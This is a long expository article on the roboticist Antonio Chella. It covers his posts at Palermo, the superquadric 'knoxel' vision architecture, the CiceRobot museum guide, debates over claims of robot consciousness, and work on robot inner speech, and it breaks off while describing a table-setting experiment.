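# Antonio Chella: career, robots and organizing work in machine consciousness

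## Career and posts at the University of Palermo

Antonio Chella is an Italian engineer, professor of robotics at the University of Palermo and director of its RoboticsLab. He is known for his work on machine consciousness. With two colleagues, he designed an architecture for robot vision and later extended it to robot self-consciousness. His group has run robots that guide museum visitors and robots that talk to themselves while they work. He also founded the first journal on machine consciousness.

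Chella's main research has been on cognitive architectures for robots. A cognitive architecture is a design that specifies the parts of a mind-like system, such as perception, memory and reasoning, and how they exchange information. Machine consciousness, also called artificial consciousness, is the study of whether and how a machine could be conscious, and the building of machines modelled on conscious processes. Much of the difficulty lies in phenomenal experience, which is what it is like to perceive or feel something. Philosophers use the term qualia for the individual qualities of this experience, such as how red looks or how a toothache feels.

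In *Towards Robot Consciousness*, a lecture to Italian members of the engineers' association IEEE, Chella (2024) gave the field two aims. The first is to draw on biological consciousness to build robots that show "experiential and functional consciousness", and the second is to use robots to study consciousness in people and animals. The second aim does not depend on the first, because a robot that feels nothing could still be a useful working model of how attention or self-monitoring fits together. *Machine Consciousness and Creativity*, an earlier seminar announcement from Queen Mary University of London, defines the field more modestly as "concerning computational models of consciousness", which leaves open whether any of the models would be conscious.

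### Education and chairs

Chella was born in Florence in 1961 and has made his university career in Palermo. The dates come from Conscious Robots' *Antonio Chella* (2008), a profile on a website about the field. He took his laurea, the Italian university degree, in electronic engineering at Palermo in 1988, with honours. His doctorate, in computer engineering, followed in 1993, with a thesis on neural networks for robot vision. (A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units; it learns from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections.)

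The University of Palermo employed Chella as a researcher from 1992 and made him associate professor in 1998 and professor of robotics in 2001. The earliest paper listed in CSAuthors' *Antonio Chella*, a computer science bibliography, dates from 1991.

Chella's chair is in robotics, but the ministry classifies the post under computer engineering. His University of Palermo staff page, *Antonio Chella*, gives his sector as IINF-05/A, the code for information-processing systems. The classification fits his research interests, which Conscious Robots listed in 2008 as artificial consciousness, three-dimensional vision, neural networks, cooperating robots and the design of software agents. Most of these concern a robot's computing rather than its motors and joints.

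### Gaglio and Frixione

Salvatore Gaglio is one of the two most important collaborators in Chella's early work. He is a computer engineer at Palermo, where he taught artificial intelligence and the fundamentals of programming. Both men have also worked with the research institute ICAR-CNR. Its page *Salvatore Gaglio* lists his research themes as the conceptual side of knowledge representation (how to write down facts so that a program can reason with them), human-machine interaction, and deep learning. That page still lists him as a full professor, but the University of Palermo's *Salvatore Gaglio* now lists him as emeritus.

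According to his *Curriculum vitae*, Marcello Frixione graduated in philosophy in 1986 and took a doctorate in the philosophy of science in 1993, both at Genoa. In 1997 he held a post as researcher in computer science in the communication department at Salerno. He became associate professor of philosophy and theory of language there in 2002 and full professor in 2007, then transferred to Genoa in 2011. The University of Turin's *Genoa Unit* describes him as professor of logic and philosophy of cognitive science. He has long worked on what concepts are, how a computer might represent them, and what part the notion of computation should play in explaining the mind.

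Chella, Frixione and Gaglio published *A cognitive architecture for artificial vision* in 1997 and *A cognitive architecture for robot self-consciousness* in 2008; both are in the university's publication record, University of Palermo's *Chella, Antonio*. Because they published jointly, their training is almost the only evidence of who contributed which ideas. It matches the design fairly well. The architecture turns camera data into geometric shapes and the shapes into statements of logic. The work with camera data is close to Chella's thesis, while the work with logic is knowledge representation, the field of both Gaglio and Frixione. The stage between the two raises the question of what form a concept takes when it is neither a raw image nor a word. Philosophers and psychologists had argued over this question long before engineers needed an answer, and Frixione had the most direct preparation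 for it of the three.

Chella continued to work with Frixione and Gaglio after the first design. Frixione's publication list includes two 2017 papers written with Chella and the computer scientist Antonio Lieto. In one, they argue that geometric representations of concepts could serve as a common language between the levels of a cognitive architecture. Chella and Gaglio were co-authors as late as 2024, on a paper about robot thinking and creativity listed in *Chella, Antonio*, the publication list kept by Italy's National Research Council (CNR).

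### The RoboticsLab

The laboratory dates from 1998, the year Chella became associate professor. The founding date comes from *Robotics*, a Fondazione Mondo Digitale notice that the lab had joined a network of 45 organisations working towards a national strategy for robotics in schools.

The laboratory's departmental affiliation has changed at least twice, though the changes were probably more administrative than scientific. In 2008 it belonged to the Department of Computer Engineering (DINFO). It then became part of a larger department that combined chemical, managerial, computer and mechanical engineering (DICGIM), and it now belongs to the Department of Engineering. Chella's staff page lists him under Engineering but gives the location of his office hours as DICGIM, building 6, where the laboratory is also located.

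At the time of the Fondazione Mondo Digitale notice, the lab concentrated on cognitive robotics, emotion and consciousness in robots, learning by imitation, and humanoids. The university's publication record includes several papers from between 2005 and 2008 on how a robot can learn a hand posture or the goal of an action by watching someone. The lab had also entered the robot football competition RoboCup and built CiceRobot, a tour guide for the archaeological museum in Agrigento. With Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University, it was experimenting with Telenoid, a humanoid with deliberately minimal features, for telepresence, in which a person speaks and acts through a robot elsewhere.

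*Verso Una Palermo per Tutti*, a plan that Chella, Sorbello and colleagues drew up with the city government, proposed using robots to help disabled people visit sites in Palermo, starting with the Cappella Palatina, the city's Arab-Norman palace chapel. An autistic visitor would ride through the chapel in a two-seat wheelchair pushed by the family, with Telenoid in the other seat as guide. People unable to leave home would steer a small NAO humanoid around the chapel remotely with movements of the face or eyes. Patients with the motor neurone disease ALS who could not move at all would steer it through a headset that reads brain signals. Visitors who could travel to the site but not walk around it would have a self-driving wheelchair that described the sights. The document reports no trials, but the plan shows how far the lab's practical work had moved towards care and assistance, with hospital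 specialists in autism and ALS as partners.

That emphasis persists in the department's current sheet on the University of Palermo's *Laboratorio di Robotica*, alongside other work. The sheet first lists an avatar that acts as the alter ego of a social-media influencer, then a robot to support healthy ageing and make physiotherapy easier, and a robot that conducts an orchestra. It then lists broader themes, including artificial consciousness, the sense of self and inner speech in robots, and the ethics of AI and robotics. The lab has two Pepper humanoids, one NAO, and computer workstations.

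The sheet is partly advertising and includes a claim that the avatar will change social interactions, so other evidence of the projects is useful. CSAuthors lists a March 2025 paper on lifelike avatars with a personal style of conversation, which is presumably the influencer project or its groundwork. Two other papers, at least one of them from 2025, concern a robot that gives dietary advice, one version of which has inner speech. They are closely related to the healthy-ageing work and suggest that the consciousness research and the applied research share software.

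On 13 May 2026, a robot and the conductor Michelangelo Galeati conducted an ensemble together in public at the University of Calabria. The programme of film music included the opening theme of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the theme from *The Terminator*. According to *An AI-powered robot conductor for the MUSIC4D project* (2026), from AEC, the association of European conservatoires, cameras track gestures and capture the beat in real time, nearby computers process the data with little delay, and the robot adapts to tempo and to emotional feedback from players and audience. AEC gives no measurement of how well the robot detects emotion. Giancarlo Fortino's laboratory at Calabria developed the platform, with Chella's lab as a collaborator, as part of a project that the Palermo conservatory coordinates.

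The sheet omits Chella's recent work on robot swarms and on the use of quantum computing or quantum models for swarms, creativity and music. CNR's list includes thirteen publications dated 2022 to 2025, and he wrote eleven of them with Maria Mannone on these subjects. By this count, swarms and quantum methods make up a good deal of his recent writing.

### Administrative posts and the research council

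According to the biography attached to his 2024 lecture, Chella previously directed the university's Department of Computer Engineering and its Interdepartmental Center for Knowledge Technologies (CITC), chaired the graduate programme in computer engineering, and coordinated the doctoral programme in technological innovation engineering. Gaglio has also coordinated that doctoral programme.

The biography gives no years for these posts, but Chella headed the department at some point around 2009 to 2014, after he had held his chair for some years. Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Antonio Chella*, written while he was head, also calls him editor-in-chief of the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, which had that name from 2009 to 2014.

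Outside the university, Chella's main tie is to ICAR-CNR, the National Research Council's institute for high-performance computing and networking, which has a branch in Palermo. ICAR-CNR's *Antonio Chella* lists him as a research associate and a member of its group Cognitive Systems for Robotics. A longer biography from the institute, also titled *Antonio Chella*, says he writes papers with ICAR's researchers and takes part in the group's activities. The university is his employer, but his connection to ICAR-CNR is close, and the Queen Mary announcement called the lab he heads the robotics laboratory "of the University of Palermo and CNR".

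Chella led projects funded by the Italian research ministry, CNR, the Italian Space Agency, the European Union and the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, according to the biography for his seminar at Catanzaro (2025). The biography does not give the amounts or years.

### Present posts, and how far to trust the biographies

As of late 2026, Chella is a full professor of robotics at Palermo, director of the RoboticsLab in the Department of Engineering, and a research associate of ICAR-CNR. The newest dated official page, the University of Palermo's *Professor Antonio Chella* (21 October 2025), confirms the professorship and the directorship. In a May 2026 review of Chella's latest book, the philosopher Riccardo Manzotti still described him as a full professor at Palermo.

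Many of the biographies of Chella in circulation are copies of one another, so several that agree provide little more evidence than one. Interalia Magazine's *Archive of Author* prints ICAR-CNR's text word for word, including a sentence about co-authorship with ICAR's researchers that makes sense only on the institute's own site. The 2024 version repeats most of this wording and adds *The New York Times* to the list of newspapers that have covered him.

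One source is enough for posts and degrees, because the university knows whom it employs and a false claim to have directed a department would be easy to expose. Such sources can still contain small errors. The Catanzaro text calls Chella co-author of *Artificial Consciousness* (2007), a collection that he and Manzotti edited. It also calls him a senior fellow of "the Italian national academy", which probably means the Accademia Nazionale di Scienze, Lettere ed Arti di Palermo. Gaglio was president of that academy in December 2015, when Chella gave the lecture that opened its year, according to its poster *Robotica e psicologia* (2015). The claim of more than 200 publications is better supported, since CSAuthors, which covers computer science, lists at least 188 between 1991 and 2025.

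A count of papers doesn't measure influence, because it doesn't show whether anybody built on the work. Newspaper articles show public interest in conscious robots, which is easy to arouse. The Queen Mary and Catanzaro biographies both call *Artificial Consciousness* a reference work in its field, but each appeared in a notice for a talk by one of the book's editors.

In *Il robot emozionato*, Manzotti (2026) places Chella among the first to take up the possibility of a conscious robot. This is closer to an outside judgement, but Manzotti was part of that history himself. He says that he and Chella shared an early manifesto on machine consciousness about twenty-five years ago.

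## The vision architecture built with Frixione and Gaglio

In the 1990s, Chella, Frixione and Gaglio tried to use a robot's camera to give meaning to its logical symbols. A program can reason correctly with a symbol such as "hammer" even if nothing connects the symbol to real hammers. Gaglio noted in *Performance Aspects In A Complex Cognitive Architecture For Artificial Vision* (1995) that symbols in classical reasoning systems relate to abstract entities. The people who read the output connect the symbols to the world themselves. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in a 1990 paper.

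A robot has to turn its camera's grid of brightness values into statements it can plan with, such as "there is a column on the left". Programs of the time could find edges, contours and textures in an image, and other programs could reason over statements about a scene. In *Understanding dynamic scenes* (2000), Chella, Frixione and Gaglio wrote that a link between these two kinds of representation was missing, and they proposed a geometric one.

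### The three areas

Chella, Frixione and Gaglio published the basic design in *A cognitive architecture for artificial vision* (1997). It has three areas. The subconceptual area processes sensor data and extracts three-dimensional shapes. The conceptual area holds those shapes as points in a geometric space, without words. The linguistic area describes the scene in formal logic, using terms such as Armchair and Left_of that get their meaning from the points they stand for.

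Chella and Gaglio (2008) explained in *In Search of Computational Correlates of Artificial Qualia* that the areas run at the same time and that information can travel in both directions. The system can therefore describe a shape it has detected or look for a shape that matches a description. The linguistic area keeps general definitions (a hammer has a handle and a head) separate from facts about the present scene (this object is a hammer). Its definitions are deliberately limited to what the robot needs for drawing inferences, and the system represents the remaining information geometrically.

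The idea for the conceptual area comes from the Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. A conceptual space is a geometric space whose dimensions are qualities, such as brightness, weight, pitch or position. Each thing is a point, and the distance between two points measures how dissimilar the things are. Plain logic has no such measure, because nothing in the symbols "box", "cylinder" and "cat" indicates that a box is more like a cylinder than like a cat.

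Gärdenfors also proposed Criterion P, the rule that a natural category corresponds to a convex region in some suitable conceptual space. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Natural categories, in the sense of the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, are the ones that children learn first and that people usually apply fastest. The rule implies that whatever lies between two members of such a category is also a member. If the category of cylinders includes one 4 units long and one 8 units long, it also includes the one halfway between them, which is 6 units long.

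### Superquadrics and knoxels

To use the theory in a vision system, the designers had to choose the dimensions. They set out their choice most fully in *Conceptual Spaces for Computer Vision Representations* (2001). Every point in their space is a superquadric, a simple solid that can be a box, a cylinder, an ellipsoid or something between these. Computer graphics already used superquadrics widely, and vision researchers had methods for fitting them to images even when one object partly hid another. Chella had worked on this stage with Edoardo Ardizzone, and the system they described recovers three-dimensional shape from grey-level images and represents the scene as superquadrics.

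The surface of a superquadric follows from three equations:

x = ax · cos^ε1(η) · cos^ε2(ω)

y = ay · cos^ε1(η) · sin^ε2(ω)

z = az · sin^ε1(η)

The angles η and ω locate points on the surface, much as latitude and longitude do on a globe. The lengths ax, ay and az scale the solid along its three axes. The exponents ε1 and ε2, called form factors, control the roundness of its vertical profile and its horizontal cross-section, respectively. If both are 1, the solid is an ellipsoid. Values well below 1 make it squarer, and values above 1 make it more pointed. A small ε1 with an ε2 of 1 therefore gives a cylinder, with a flat top and a round cross-section.

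These five numbers give the shape. Three coordinates for the centre and three angles for the orientation give its placement, for 11 numbers in all. The designers called a point defined by these 11 numbers a knoxel, by analogy with "pixel", because it is the smallest unit of knowledge at this level. The numbers leave out colour and texture, so a red box and a green box with the same size and placement are the same knoxel.

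Chella and colleagues measured the distance between two knoxels as

d = ws · ||shape difference|| + wd · ||displacement difference||

where the double bars mean ordinary straight-line length, and the weights ws and wd set how much shape and placement count.

Suppose a robot remembers a cylinder with axes (1, 1, 4) and form factors (0.1, 1). It now sees a box in the same place, with the same axes but form factors (0.1, 0.1), and a cylinder identical to the remembered one but 5 units away. All three have the same orientation. The box differs from the remembered cylinder by 0.9 in shape and 0 in placement, and the distant cylinder differs by 0 in shape and 5 in placement. With both weights at 1, the box is the closer match, at 0.9 against 5. If wd, the weight on placement, drops to 0.1, the distant cylinder is the closer match, at 0.5 against 0.9. A low wd suits a robot identifying what kind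 of object it sees, and a high one suits a robot checking whether anything has changed in a particular spot.

The formula also adds lengths, angles and exponents as though they were the same sort of quantity. If the units in the illustration are metres and the robot switches to centimetres, the distant cylinder's value goes from 0.5 to 50 while the box's stays at 0.9, and the ranking reverses again. Someone therefore has to tune the weights for each set of units and each task. The open problems Chella and colleagues listed included choosing the right dimensions and finding a distance that captures the relevant relations between shapes.

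Their evidence that the space satisfies Criterion P came from a 1992 study with Ardizzone. A single-layer perceptron, a simple neural network that can only separate points with a flat boundary, could tell the knoxels of boxes, cylinders and spheres apart. If a flat boundary separates two groups of points, a convex region can be drawn around each without overlap. This result is encouraging for basic solids, which superquadrics describe especially well, but it is much weaker evidence about chairs or tools, which vary in ways that five shape numbers cannot capture.

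### How the system recognizes a hammer

A hammer is too complex for one superquadric, so the system represents it with two knoxels, one for the handle and one for the head. A chair needs a knoxel for the seat and more for the legs. The system then has to find the right combination of parts in a scene that may contain many other shapes.

The system looks for the parts of an object with a focus of attention, which Chella and colleagues compared to a spot of light moving over the scene. The focus goes to a zone of the conceptual space where the system expects one part. If a suitable knoxel is there, the focus moves to where the next part should be. When the system has found all the parts, it has enough evidence to assert that the object is present.

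Two kinds of expectation steer the focus. Linguistic expectations come from definitions in the linguistic area. When the system finds a long thin cylinder that could be a handle, it hypothesizes that a hammer is present and looks for a head, because the definition of a hammer includes one. Associative expectations come from experience. If the system has seen several scenes in which a hammer lay near a box, it learns to look for a box whenever it finds a hammer, although no definition connects them.

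A Hopfield network with time delays implements both kinds. A Hopfield network is a neural network that stores patterns as stable states and, given part of a pattern, settles into the whole. Delayed connections move it from one stable state to the next after a short time, so it can recall a sequence. In this architecture, the sequence is the order in which attention moves between the parts.

In 2001 the designers described the concept "hammer" as a pair of sets, one of handles and one of heads. Taken literally, this means the system would recognize any handle and any head as a hammer, even if they lay on opposite sides of the room. Chella and Gaglio later described the concept as a set of pairs, each consisting of the handle and head of one particular hammer, which keeps the information about how the parts fit together. This description still defines a hammer by its shape alone, so it would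 include a wooden model of a hammer but not a stone used to drive in nails.

Chella and colleagues compared the scheme with three other approaches to recognition. Feature spaces also represent objects as points, but they usually treat each object as a whole and use features chosen to tell classes apart. Recognition by components divides objects into solid parts, as the Palermo design does, but usually lists the relations between parts separately and has no ready measure of similarity. Shimon Edelman's Chorus of Prototypes describes an object by its distances from a set of stored objects, also without regard to parts. Chella and colleagues concluded that conceptual spaces generalize the most common approaches, which is a claim about what the format can express. The 2001 paper does not test the four methods on the same images, so it gives no evidence that the Palermo system recognized more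 objects than the others.

The 1997 paper reports results from an experimental implementation of the system, though its abstract gives no test scenes or scores. *An architecture for autonomous agents exploiting conceptual representations* (1998) applies the same three-part scheme to a robot that had to build a description of its working environment. For that robot, the lowest level also contained its basic behaviours.

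### Moving scenes and actions

A static knoxel cannot represent a person walking past. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio worked from the hypothesis that people perceive a simple motion as a single whole, so they made the motion part of the knoxel rather than storing a series of snapshots.

Each of the 11 numbers becomes a function of time, which the system breaks into harmonics, the regular waves of different frequencies that add up to the function. Engineers use the same technique to split a sound into its component tones. If a box slides back and forth around a point 2 metres away, by half a metre each way, one position coordinate has a constant part of 2, a first harmonic of 0.5, and zero for all other harmonics. A box at rest has only constant parts, so the new space contains the old static one.

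The drawback is a larger space. If the system keeps a constant and three harmonics for each of the 11 numbers, with a sine and a cosine part for each harmonic, the space grows from 11 dimensions to 77.

A set of knoxels that move at the same time forms a situation, such as a robot rolling towards an obstacle. Chella and Gaglio included the robot itself in such scenes, along with objects and people. An action is a change from one situation to another, and an instantaneous event marks the boundary between them. In the linguistic area, for example, the action Avoid has a blocked path as its precondition and a free path as its effect. Each knoxel also carries a yes-or-no mark that records whether the robot perceives the thing or only imagines it. The robot can therefore use one format for what it sees, its goals and dangers to avoid.

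This let the group connect vision with existing logics of action. In *Symbolic and conceptual representation of dynamic scenes*, Gaglio, Chella and Frixione interpreted the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world, in terms of conceptual spaces. *Understanding dynamic scenes* illustrated the approach with a vision system for scenes of people moving and interacting.

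The architecture required heavy computation. Chella and Gaglio wrote that a robot would have to reconstruct the moving scene in three dimensions and match it to the camera image in real time. They said the methods of the day could do this only for simplified scenes with a few objects and slow motions. Faster computers have since eased part of the difficulty, but designers must still decide which dimensions a space should have and how to weight them. A design paper with a working prototype shows that engineers can build the parts and fit them together. Only trials could show whether the scheme would cope with a place like a cluttered kitchen, where hundreds of objects are soft, broken or half hidden.

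### Self-consciousness as perception of an inner world

Chella and Gaglio presented *A Cognitive Approach to Robot Self-Consciousness* at a symposium in Virginia in 2007. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio (2008) made a fuller proposal in *A cognitive architecture for robot self-consciousness*, distinguishing a robot's first-order perception of the outer world from its higher-order perception of its own inner world. On their account, higher-order perception is what makes a robot self-conscious.

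They modelled this with second-order points. An ordinary knoxel represents a shape and its motion, while a second-order point represents an agent capable of introspection, which may be the robot itself, a person or another robot. The robot thus represents itself in the same format as it represents others, and it could in principle use the same mechanism to understand itself and to work out what others perceive.

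The proposal resembles an established philosophical theory, on which a mental state is conscious when its owner has a kind of inner perception of it. Critics object that representing a state differs from feeling it. An ordinary computer logs its own processes, and few people think this makes it conscious. Defenders can answer that a log is too crude, and that the right sort of inner perception would be richer and would guide behaviour. The second-order points do not settle the dispute, because they specify what the robot represents but not whether any representation comes with experience.

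The designers were at least sometimes careful on this point. When Chella and Gaglio wrote about a robot's "artificial qualia", they called the usage somewhat metaphorical and did not assume that the robot truly experiences anything. The 2008 paper on self-consciousness calls the model effective but again warns about its computational requirements, and it lists as future work a robot that can summarize its own past experiences.

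The more recent paper *The Pretty Hard Problem and Robot Consciousness* goes further and distinguishes agents with phenomenal consciousness from agents without it by whether they integrate symbolic abstractions with perceptual patterns. The Palermo architecture links its symbols to shapes recovered from camera images, so on a generous reading of this test it would have been a candidate for phenomenal consciousness in 1997, when its designers presented it as a vision system. This is a reason to doubt that the test is sufficient as it stands, since explaining how "hammer" comes to refer to hammers does not explain why seeing one should feel like anything.

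### Learned vision and the 2017 revision

Computer vision has since moved away from hand-built shape models. Most systems now learn their own features from large numbers of images, so their designers don't have to choose a shape model such as superquadrics in advance. Convolutional neural networks, which led this change, need little or no image preprocessing, as Lieto, Chella and Frixione acknowledged in *Conceptual Spaces for Cognitive Architectures* (2017).

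Researchers have also added learning to the kind of architecture the Palermo group pioneered. In 2025, Schneider, Krause and colleagues published *Instruction-Based Self-Supervised Online Training of the Perceptual Subsystem*, about a robot that has a cognitive architecture and continues to train its perceptual system while in use. Their starting point was that traditional AI systems often assume a closed world, whose contents the designers know in advance, and so adapt poorly when things change. The paper's running title is "Object Representations via Superellipsoids". Superellipsoids belong to the superquadric family, so simple solids may still be useful as a compact summary of what a robot has learned to see.

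The Palermo group also began to let data determine where categories lie. In a later framework by Pirrone and Chella, which keeps Gärdenfors's geometry, the robot has several conceptual spaces for colour, texture, shape and position, and it finds concepts as dense clusters of points. The centre of a cluster is the concept's prototype, and the smallest convex region around the cluster sets the concept's boundary.

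In 2017, Lieto and colleagues proposed a more general role for conceptual spaces, as a common language through which logical symbols, neural networks and diagram-like representations could interact within one cognitive architecture. The paper is theoretical and does not test a combined system.

Its main example is Pina, a zebra with polka dots. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pina might score 0.97 as an example of a polka-dot zebra but only 0.2 as an example of a zebra. Standard logics with degrees of truth rule this out, because "zebra and polka-dot thing" can never score higher than "zebra" alone. In a conceptual space, each concept is a region with its most typical member at the centre, and the combined concept is the overlap of the two regions. Pina can lie in the middle of the overlap even though she is far from the centre of either region.

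The solution works for zebras because a polka-dot zebra is still a zebra. It is harder to apply to a stone lion, which is not a lion and so would fall outside the lion region, leaving no overlap to put it in. Geometry improves on simple logic here, but it needs more rules for combinations in which one word changes the meaning of the other.

Lieto and colleagues complained that the inner layers of neural networks are opaque and that complex reasoning and planning are hard to implement in them. The second complaint is outdated, since large learned models now do a great deal of both, but opacity remains a problem. Lieto and colleagues suggested reading the units of a network as prototypes in a conceptual space, so that an engineer could measure how close an input is to each one. They distinguished such spaces from word embeddings, in which a program learns to represent each word as a point by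 analysing large amounts of text. Distance reflects similarity in both, but the individual dimensions of an embedding have no meaning that a person can recognize, whereas a dimension of a conceptual space is something like length or brightness.

To illustrate diagram-like representations, they borrowed a puzzle from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. If B is to the right of A, and C is to the right of B, then C is normally to the right of A. Around a small circular table this can fail, because A and C may sit opposite each other. A logical system would need many detailed rules to cover such cases, but a system that represents the seats in space can inspect the arrangement. They similarly suggested tracking a changing object by treating its successive states as a path through the conceptual space. If the object is briefly hidden behind something, the robot can fill in the missing stretch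 and identify what emerges.

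## Robots in a museum and in experiments with people

CiceRobot guided visitors around the Sala Giove, a hall of the Archaeological Museum of Agrigento in Sicily, in two sessions. It was an RWI B21, a wheeled research robot with sonar, a laser rangefinder and a video camera that could turn and tilt. The first session ran from January to June 2005 with an earlier version of the software. The second, from March to July 2006, used the version that Chella and Macaluso (2007) described in *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator of Robot and Environment*.

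Museums are harder for robots than laboratories because visitors move about, stand in the way and usually know nothing about robotics. Chella, Liotta and Macaluso (2007) reported in *CiceRobot* that their robot worked as a full museum guide and could adapt its tour to visitors' preferences. It used the Palermo architecture, which places a conceptual space between sensor processing and logic.

### The perception loop

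Chella and Macaluso gave the guide robot CiceRobot a perception loop to help it keep track of where it is. The loop compares the camera image with the image expected if the robot's estimate of its position is right.

The loop begins when the controller sends a command to the motors and a copy to a simulator, which holds a three-dimensional model of the hall with the robot in it. The real robot moves, and its camera takes a picture. The simulated robot makes the same move, and the simulator draws the picture a camera in that spot would take. A comparison program finds the long vertical edges in the camera picture, looks for the same edges in the simulated one, and measures how much their arrangement differs. The simulator uses this error to correct the simulated robot's position and passes the result to the controller, which adjusts its plans.

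A single comparison can mislead because two spots in a hall may look alike. The simulator therefore keeps many guesses about where the robot is, a technique called a particle filter, and draws a separate picture for each. Suppose the robot is 2 metres from a column half a metre wide, and the column's edges are 125 pixels apart in the camera picture. A guess that the robot is 2.1 metres away predicts edges about 119 pixels apart, and a guess of 2.5 metres predicts 100. The first guess has the smaller error, so it gets more weight. The filter keeps only the guesses with the most weight. After the next motor command, it generates new guesses from those it kept and compares again, repeating the process until the guesses converge on a single moving point.

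Long vertical edges are a sensible choice because columns and door frames, unlike visitors, do not move. The method still depends on the model of the hall. It uses the error to correct the robot's position, not the model, so if staff moved a display case, the simulator would keep predicting its edges in the old place.

The same simulator let the robot plan its route. Chella, Frixione and Gaglio called this "planning by imagination" in a paper listed in the 2005 *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* of AISB, the British society for AI research. The robot simulates the results of its possible actions, picks an action by a criterion such as how close its result comes to the goal, and repeats from that result until the plan is complete. It checks whether an action is possible by inspecting the geometry of the simulated scene, whereas a classical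 planner would reason from a list of facts.

To test the loop, Chella and Macaluso compared the robot's path on a tour with its path when it relied on wheel odometry alone. Odometry estimates position from how far the wheels turn, and its errors add up because wheels slip and nothing corrects the estimate. The two paths were almost the same at first but soon diverged. They came close again when the robot turned right into the corridor on its way back, then diverged again.

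This is reasonable evidence that the loop helped the robot keep track of its position. The size of the improvement is unclear because Chella and Macaluso plotted the gap between the two paths but gave no figures for how far either was from the robot's true position. Odometry alone was also a weak baseline. Positioning based on the robot's laser rangefinder would have been a harder comparison.

Chella and Macaluso wrote that the loop lets the robot be aware of its position. Awareness here means having a good estimate of that position and using it, which a ship's autopilot also does. The test does not measure awareness in any stronger sense, since a robot that felt nothing could have followed the same path.

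Besides CiceRobot, the group had another robot guide, for the University of Palermo's Botanical Garden, in which it also implemented the self-consciousness architecture with its higher-order perceptions.

### The claim about the robot's experience

Chella and Macaluso made the much bolder claim that the picture the simulator draws "constitutes the phenomenal experience of the robot".

Chella and Macaluso started from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's distinction between sensation, which is about what is happening to oneself, and perception, which is about what is happening in the outside world. They classed the camera picture and the simulated picture as sensations because both show the scene from where the robot stands. They classed the three-dimensional model as perception because it describes the hall from no particular viewpoint. The simulated picture turns the robot's perception back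 into the form of a sensation, so the robot can compare it with the camera picture.

Chella and Gaglio repeated the claim almost word for word in their paper on artificial qualia, although they left open whether robots can have real experiences. They added that no inner observer has to look at the picture, because the picture is the end result of the process. They also compared the robot to a person looking at an armchair, who sees only its front surfaces but perceives a whole armchair. The robot likewise represents whole armchairs and columns.

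The analogy is fair only as a description of what the robot represents. Particle filters are a standard way for robots to work out where they are, so if matching predicted sensor data with real data were enough for experience, many ordinary delivery robots would have it.

In their introduction to the AISB volume, Ron Chrisley, Rob Clowes and Steve Torrance distinguished weak machine consciousness, which only models conscious states, from strong machine consciousness, which aims at machines that have experiences. The weak reading is easier to defend, because it treats "phenomenal experience" as a label for the part of the model that stands for experience in a person. Chella and Gaglio did not keep to this reading consistently. They concluded that a robot with artificial phenomenology performs complex tasks better than an "unconscious" reactive robot. The quotation marks are theirs, but the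 contrast still suggests that the first robot was conscious, when the difference was that one of them corrected its position by sight.

### The intermediate level fallacy

Chella later co-wrote a critique that bears on his own claim. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy*, Manzotti and Chella (2018) argued that the leading approaches to robot consciousness share a mistake. Theorists first propose something that seems easier to explain than consciousness, such as a way of handling information, and then weaken their notion of consciousness until it amounts to little more than that.

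One of Manzotti and Chella's examples is global workspace theory, which says that a central workspace in the mind broadcasts information to many specialised processes. The workspace is the intermediate level. The second step is to say that being conscious is just having centralized access to information in this way. Manzotti and Chella objected that nobody had explained why information in the workspace could not be unconscious. They made similar complaints about theories that appeal to integrated information, the body, action or intelligence.

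The CiceRobot claim fits the pattern. Its intermediate level is the match between the simulated picture and the camera picture. Its watered-down version of consciousness is "what the robot sees at a given instant", which is how Chella and Macaluso explained phenomenal experience. The later argument counts against the claim if they meant it literally. If it was a metaphor, they avoided the fallacy but didn't address whether the robot had experiences. In 2018 Chella and Manzotti wrote that nobody had claimed anything close to a feeling in an artefact, so by then Chella apparently did not take the CiceRobot claim literally.

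Manzotti and Chella proposed instead that experience is entirely outside the agent. When someone sees a yellow banana, the banana is yellow and slightly bent but nothing in the brain is, so they identified the experience with the banana. On this view, CiceRobot's experience, if it had any, would be the columns and armchairs in the hall rather than the picture in its simulator.

Dreams and hallucinations are an obvious difficulty because the object seems to be missing. Manzotti and Chella replied that these experiences consist of objects from the past that still have effects through the person's nervous system. They also addressed the objection that one object can look different to two people, arguing that physical properties are relative, as a car's speed is, so the same banana can have different colours relative to different bodies.

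Manzotti and Chella's proposal also has a problem like the one they found in other theories. A security camera pointed at a banana interacts with it too, and few people would say that the camera has an experience. They wrote of a body with sensory, motor and cognitive capabilities, but they then need to explain why those capabilities matter. They could answer that nothing has to produce the experience, because the object already is the experience. A critic could reply that this redefines experience as something easier to find, which is very close to weakening the concept.

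### Inner speech

In its best-known recent work, the group gives robots inner speech. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that children first hear instructions from adults, then repeat them aloud to themselves, and eventually say them silently. Psychologists have linked inner speech to self-awareness and self-control, which is one reason it interests researchers in machine consciousness.

Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2023) outlined how the architecture works in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*. Working memory attaches word labels to what the sensors detect. Each label calls up related concepts from declarative memory, a network of facts about the robot's domain. The robot says these concepts aloud, and they return to working memory as though the robot had just heard them, so they can call up further concepts. A fork might bring up "plate", which might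 bring up "napkin". The loop stops when no new concepts emerge.

Pipitone and Chella had earlier used this architecture to make a robot recognize itself in a mirror by reasoning in words about whose reflection it was. Researchers use mirror tests to study self-recognition in animals. Passing the test by inference from concepts in memory is an achievement in reasoning, but it would not require any experience of being a self.

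The 2023 study tested how people respond to such a robot. Its 51 participants, mostly engineering and psychology students at Palermo, had an average age of 25, and none had met a robot in person before. Each worked with a Pepper humanoid to set a table according to rules of etiquette. Because of the pandemic, they used a tablet app instead of a real table. Participants could drag the cutlery into place or choose a request from a list for the robot to carry out on the screen.

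In the control group, the robot spoke only to the participant, in formal language. In the other group, it also talked to itself. If a participant called Bill asked it to put the knife on the wrong side of the plate, it asked itself aloud whether Bill didn't know the rule or was testing it, before asking him whether he really wanted to break the rule. If he said yes, it said to itself that it didn't want to disappoint him. A doubled voice, rainbow-coloured lights and a motionless body marked its remarks to itself as inner speech.

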